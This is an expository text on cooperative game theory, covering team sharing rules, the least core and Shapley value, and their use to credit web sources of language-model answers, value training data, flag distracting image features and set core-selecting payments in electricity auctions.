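For a smooth sharing rule, the proof is short. A partner works efficiently only if they receive the whole of each extra unit they produce. With n partners, that takes n units of pay for each unit of output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a longer proof that also covers rules with sudden jumps in pay. Suppose output is too low by a small amount ε. Any one of the partners could be responsible, so the rule has to cut each partner's pay by about ε, enough to have deterred them. Total pay must then fall by about nε,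 but a balanced rule can cut it by only ε.

The partners can reach efficient effort if they are willing to give up the output when it falls short of a target. They could agree that each receives 100 if output reaches 200, and that neither receives anything otherwise. Ten hours of work is as bad for a partner as losing 50, so neither gains by slacking when the other works ten hours. Nothing is wasted as long as both keep to the plan. But if output came to 199, the two would be strongly tempted to share it after all, and a partner who expected this would have less reason to work. Neither partner working is also an equilibrium, because one partner would have to work 20 hours to reach the target alone.

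An outsider who takes the money makes the threat more believable. Alternatively, the outsider could pay each partner the whole output minus 100, much as Groves's scheme does. Each partner then gains the full 10 from every extra hour, and total pay equals output when both work ten hours. But the outsider now gains if a partner works less. If one partner works nine hours, output falls to 190 and the outsider keeps 10. That partner loses 10 in pay and saves 9.5 in effort, so the outsider could offer the partner 1 to work the shorter hours and both would gain.

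Holmstrom concludes that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships. In Makowski and Ostroy's account of the employment contract, by contrast, an employer earns a return on know-how and uses measures against shirking mainly to capture more of the value of that know-how.

The theorem no longer applies if the partners have some information about who worked harder. *How to share it out* (2017) proposes a rule that always pays out the whole output and still leads to efficient effort. It uses a ranking of the partners' efforts, which need not be perfectly accurate. Whatever one partner loses by slacking can go to the other. In the example above, an equal split leaves each partner 5 short of the full reward for an hour's work. If an extra hour raises a partner's chance of ranking first by five percentage points, a gap of 100 between the two shares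 makes up the difference. With an output of 200, the partner who ranks first would get 150 and the other 50.

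## Applications to AI-generated content, training data and electricity

Finding a core or least-core division requires knowing what every group could make alone. Nobody can know what two business partners would have earned last year without the third, but in machine learning an analyst can rerun the system with some of its inputs left out, as *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (Yan and Procaccia, 2021) points out. Researchers can therefore estimate these divisions for AI-generated answers and for training data.

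### Paying the sources of an AI answer

Harris and colleagues consider a language model that searches the web and writes an answer from the pages it finds. The creators of those pages are the participants and share a total value of 1. W(S) is the value of the answer the model would have written from the pages in S alone. To estimate it, a platform can give the model only those pages and ask the question again. A second call to the model grades the answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The same approach could apply to a video featuring several celebrities, but the platform would have to predict how popular a video with fewer of them would have been.

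With these all-or-nothing values, the core is empty unless some creator has a veto. Suppose two creators each have a page that contains the whole answer. Either creator could earn 1 alone, but there is only 1 to share, so the least core gives each ½, leaving each ½ short. If k separate groups of pages could each answer the question, some group must be short by at least 1 − 1/k.

A few wrong estimates can change the division completely. In an example from Harris and colleagues, half of the creators, group A, can produce the answer together, and nobody can produce it without all of them. Every member of A has a veto, so the core is not empty and the largest shortfall is zero. Now suppose the platform wrongly judges that the other half, group B, could also produce the answer alone. A and B then each seem to deserve the full 1, and the largest shortfall rises to ½. Half of the money goes to creators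 whose pages add nothing. With 32 creators, the platform has misjudged only about one coalition in 65,000, namely those that contain all of B but not all of A. (The paper's formula for the mistaken estimate requires both A and B, but the result holds only if either is enough.)

The share of coalitions that the platform misjudges is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Harris and colleagues prove a better limit, based on methods of drawing coalitions at random that give every creator the same chance of inclusion. The error in the largest shortfall is at most the average error in coalition values under the worst such method. In the example, one such method draws A half of the time and B half of the time, and the platform is wrong in half of the draws.

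### Finding the underpaid groups

Thirty-two pages can form more than four billion groups, so a platform cannot test them all. Harris and colleagues use constraint generation, as auctioneers do for core payments. They add a group's bound only when the current shares give that group less than the bound.

An auctioneer finds the worst-treated coalition by solving the allocation problem again. A platform has no formula for the value of a group of web pages, so it either tests groups at random or prompts the language model to pick out groups that look underpaid. Random testing guarantees that, with high probability, only a small fraction of groups receive less than their value by more than the least-core amount. When values are all-or-nothing, the search only has to find the smallest groups that can answer the question, because a larger group containing one of them is also worth at most 1 and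 receives at least as much.

The experiments used 32 questions from each of two sources, with 10 or 32 documents per question. One source was BrowseComp-Plus, a public benchmark for web research. The other was a set of questions written by an AI model, which could be answered from a single "gold" document or from a combination of 2 to 10 "evidence" documents. The remaining documents were meant to be irrelevant. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions and graded the answers, so computing each coalition's value took two calls to the model.

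The main comparison was with Yan and Procaccia's method, which draws coalitions at random and calculates the shares from those alone. With 32 documents, it used up to 8,192 calls per question. On BrowseComp-Plus, constraint generation with random testing reached the same shortfall, about 0.64, with a median of about 2,200 calls. On the AI-written questions, the two methods had almost equal shortfalls of 0.47 and 0.48. Across the tests, constraint generation with random testing needed between a third and a seventeenth as many calls as Yan and Procaccia's method.

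Asking the model for underpaid groups took even fewer calls, with medians of 64 to 145, but the shortfalls ranged from 0.51 to 0.80. The model could also propose a complete division in a single call. On average, this left a shortfall within about 20 per cent of the sampling method's on BrowseComp-Plus and within 10 per cent on the AI-written questions.

(These shortfalls come from a separate random sample of 4,096 groups and ignore the worst 1 per cent, because a single grading mistake could produce a shortfall of 1. With ten documents, Harris and colleagues could check every group. In over 90 per cent of those cases, constraint generation guided by the language model came within 0.01 of the best possible shortfall in under 100 calls.)

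Methods with similar shortfalls can credit very different documents. The sampling method gave some credit to 72 per cent of the irrelevant documents, because a random group often contains an irrelevant document alongside a useful one. When the language model chose the groups, at most 2 per cent of irrelevant documents received credit, but up to 47 per cent of gold documents received none. Choosing the most equal shares left fewer gold documents without credit but gave credit to more irrelevant ones.

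Even the best divisions are far from stable. A shortfall of 0.5 means that what some group receives is below what it could earn alone by half of the total value. The least core cannot make several sources scarce as a group when each is sufficient on its own.

Creators do not report any values here, so they cannot misstate them, but they can change what they publish. Suppose one page contains the answer and its creator receives the full 1. A rival then publishes nine copies under different names, and the model retrieves all ten pages. The least core gives each page a tenth, so the rival receives 90 per cent even though its copies add nothing. Harris and colleagues kept the documents fixed and did not test such strategies, but they found exact copies of some gold documents in BrowseComp-Plus, so copies can affect the division even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

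### Valuing training data and features

Yan and Procaccia developed their sampling method to value the examples a model learns from and the features it uses to make predictions. W(S) is the performance of a model trained using only the examples or features in S. Nearly all earlier work on this problem used the Shapley value.

Their argument for the core is mainly economic. A group of data suppliers may withdraw if it receives less than its data would earn elsewhere, and the Shapley value does not prevent this. They also cite experiments in which the core predicted better than the Shapley value how people divided payments in markets. The withdrawal argument is weaker when the aim is to explain a model's predictions, because features cannot withdraw.

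Defenders of the Shapley value usually cite four properties. The least-core division with the smallest sum of squared shares has three of them: it distributes the whole value, treats interchangeable participants alike and gives nothing to a participant who never adds anything. It lacks the fourth, linearity, so values calculated separately for each test question may not add up to the values for the whole test. Yan and Procaccia see little need for linearity, since an analyst can measure performance on the whole test directly.

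Sampling a number of coalitions roughly proportional to the number of participants is provably enough to satisfy almost all of the least-core bounds, but approximating the nucleolus can require exponentially many samples. In experiments, the least core compared well with the Shapley value when computing power was limited.

Researchers compare two ways of valuing training examples by removing the examples that each method ranks highest, retraining the model and measuring how far its accuracy falls. A larger fall suggests that the method found more important examples. In *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023) repeated this test with 200 artificial examples and with 600 pictures of dogs and fish. The least core was better at finding valuable examples, but they considered its lead on the pictures, half a percentage point, inconclusive.

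Other parts of the replication were less favourable to the least core. It was about as good as the Shapley value at finding the least valuable examples, but the Shapley value was about 50 per cent better at detecting mislabelled emails in a spam filter's training data. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado suspect that a budget of 5,000 coalitions was too small for the least core, but Yan and Procaccia had claimed that it had an advantage when budgets were small. On the artificial data, valuing each example by its marginal contribution, as VCG does, worked about as well as either method, so the replicators doubted that the data were a good test.

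Later work supports the least core's advantage over the Shapley value in finding valuable examples. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) gave each method 50,000 coalition values on data about house prices, diabetes and chatbot ratings. Removing the examples that the least core ranked highest hurt performance more than removing those that the Shapley value ranked highest. In *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026) used a least-core method that approximates the nucleolus. When they removed up to 35 per cent of the examples, choosing them with this method lowered average accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points more than choosing them with the Shapley value on artificial data, but by only 0.3 to 0.6 points more on pictures of dogs and fish.

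Data suppliers could submit copied or worthless data to earn more, but none of these studies tested this behavior. The closest check is the replication's test with noisy data. Even with heavy noise, both methods placed fewer than half of the noisy examples among the lowest-valued fifth. That noise was random, and a supplier who wanted to be paid for bad data would presumably choose errors harder to detect.

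### Participants who do harm

The least core and the Shapley value differ most when a participant helps small groups but harms the full group. Kera and colleagues give an example with four useful participants, who add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors, who add 5 each. A group also gets a bonus of 60 if it includes all four useful participants and neither distractor. All six together make 50, but the useful four could make 100 by themselves.

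| Division | Useful four, in total | Each distractor | Shortfall of the useful four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contributions (VCG) | 40 | 5 | 60 |
| Shapley value | 44 | 3 | 56 |
| Least core, smallest squares | 70 | −10 | 30 |

The marginal contributions add up to exactly 50, so VCG would need no outside money. But VCG rewards both distractors, because when only one is removed, the other still blocks the bonus. The Shapley value also rewards them, because they help in most of the groups it averages over.

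In the least core, everyone outside a group must receive at least their coalition value minus the least-core shortfall, so the group can receive at most its marginal contribution plus that shortfall. Removing both distractors raises the total value from 50 to 100, so their joint marginal contribution is −50. With a shortfall of 30, they can together receive at most −20.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) applies this limit to image classifiers. They added a red marker to every dog picture and some of the cat pictures in the training data, so the classifier associated the marker with dogs. W(S) is the classifier's score for "cat" when it is given only the parts of a picture in S. A marker can lower this score most when the cat is visible, but the Shapley value also averages over versions with most of the cat hidden. In these pictures and in a larger set of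 natural images, the Shapley value often gave distracting features more credit than the least core did.

This advantage depends on testing enough coalitions. In artificial games where Kera and colleagues used every coalition, the least-core division with the smallest sum of squares ranked every distractor below all the other participants, scoring a perfect 1.00, while the Shapley value scored 0.79. With a tenth of the coalitions, the scores fell to 0.88 and 0.55. The advantage also depends on which least-core division is chosen. In the six-participant example, one such division gives one distractor 5 and charges the other 25.

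Negative credit can help diagnose a faulty classifier, but it is harder to use as a payment because a data supplier who expected a bill would not take part. Harris and colleagues require every share to be at least zero, so their method cannot charge a creator whose page makes the answer worse.

### Buying electricity

Electricity generators, unlike web pages or training examples, report their own costs and can misstate them. A grid operator collects their offers and chooses the cheapest combination that meets demand. The value of a coalition that includes the operator is the negative of the lowest cost at which the coalition's generators could meet that demand. Because the operator is buying, the core limits how much generators can receive, and VCG payments can exceed that limit.

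*Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an operator needs 800 megawatts. One generator offers 400 for $100, another offers 400 for $400, and a third offers all 800 for $600. The first two win. If either dropped out, the cost would rise from $500 to $600, so VCG pays each one $100 more than its offer. The total is $700, although the third generator would have supplied everything for $600. The core payments nearest to VCG are $150 and $450, which add up to $600.

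If the two winners both bid zero, VCG would pay them $600 each. A company that could not profitably supply the 800 megawatts for $600 could therefore register under two names, bid zero for each half and collect $1,200. A core-selecting rule would pay the company at most $600 in total.

Many electricity markets already use locational marginal prices, which pay each generator the cost of supplying one more unit at its point on the network. *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (Karaca and Kamgarpour, 2018) proves that these payments are also in the core. Generators can still raise their payments by inflating their offers or holding back capacity. Suitable prices may also not exist, for example when a plant has a large start-up cost. Core payments still exist in those cases, but they can differ between generators at the same location, which some laws may forbid.

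Both papers compare total payments on standard test networks and on offers from a Swiss auction. The core payments here are the highest total that the core allows, at the point nearest to VCG:

| Test | Pay-as-bid | Locational prices | Core | VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-node network | $7,643 | $10,105 | $10,513 | $10,513 |
| Same network, two lines restricted | $9,715 | $10,361 | $11,220 | $11,432 |
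| 30-node network | $565 | $717 | $746 | $746 |
| 118-node network | $125,948 | $167,056 | $169,300 | $169,300 |
| Swiss reserves (millions of francs) | 2.293 | – | 2.437 | 2.529 |

VCG payments were in the core for all three original networks. Karaca and colleagues had proved that this must be so for the 14-node and 118-node networks, because power could flow anywhere and each generator's extra units became steadily more expensive. Limiting two lines in the 14-node network to 10 megawatts each put the VCG payments outside the core, and they exceeded the core payments by $212, or about 2 per cent.

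In one week of 2014, the Swiss grid operator held an auction with 67 bidders to buy reserve capacity for sudden imbalances. It had to keep the chance of a shortage below 0.2 per cent. On the same offers, the operator would have paid 92,000 francs more under VCG than under the core rule. Checking every group of winners would have taken 68 years, but constraint generation needed only four bounds on payments. Computing the core payments took 659 seconds, compared with 581 for VCG alone.

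These totals do not predict what the operator would spend under each rule. The network tests assume honest offers, which generators would have no reason to make under pay-as-bid. The Swiss auction used pay-as-bid, so the recorded offers probably already included a profit. If the companies had expected VCG payments, they might have made lower offers.

The studies examine misreporting through proofs and worked examples. As in ordinary auctions, a generator that misreports can gain at most the difference between its VCG payment and its core payment if the other offers stay fixed. In the Swiss auction, these limits add up to 92,000 francs. Karaca and colleagues also worked through a four-node network in which two losing generators collude by offering power at a price of zero. Each would spend $130 to produce its share. VCG would pay each of them $140, so they would profit, but the core rule would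 pay only $70. Neither paper computes equilibrium offers or tests how people would bid.

When electricity buyers submit bids too, core payments also protect the operator from a deficit. Karaca and Kamgarpour prove that this holds for every core-selecting rule, because the operator could refuse to trade and lose nothing. In one small network of this kind, VCG left the operator with a deficit of $34.80, while the core rule balanced the budget exactly.
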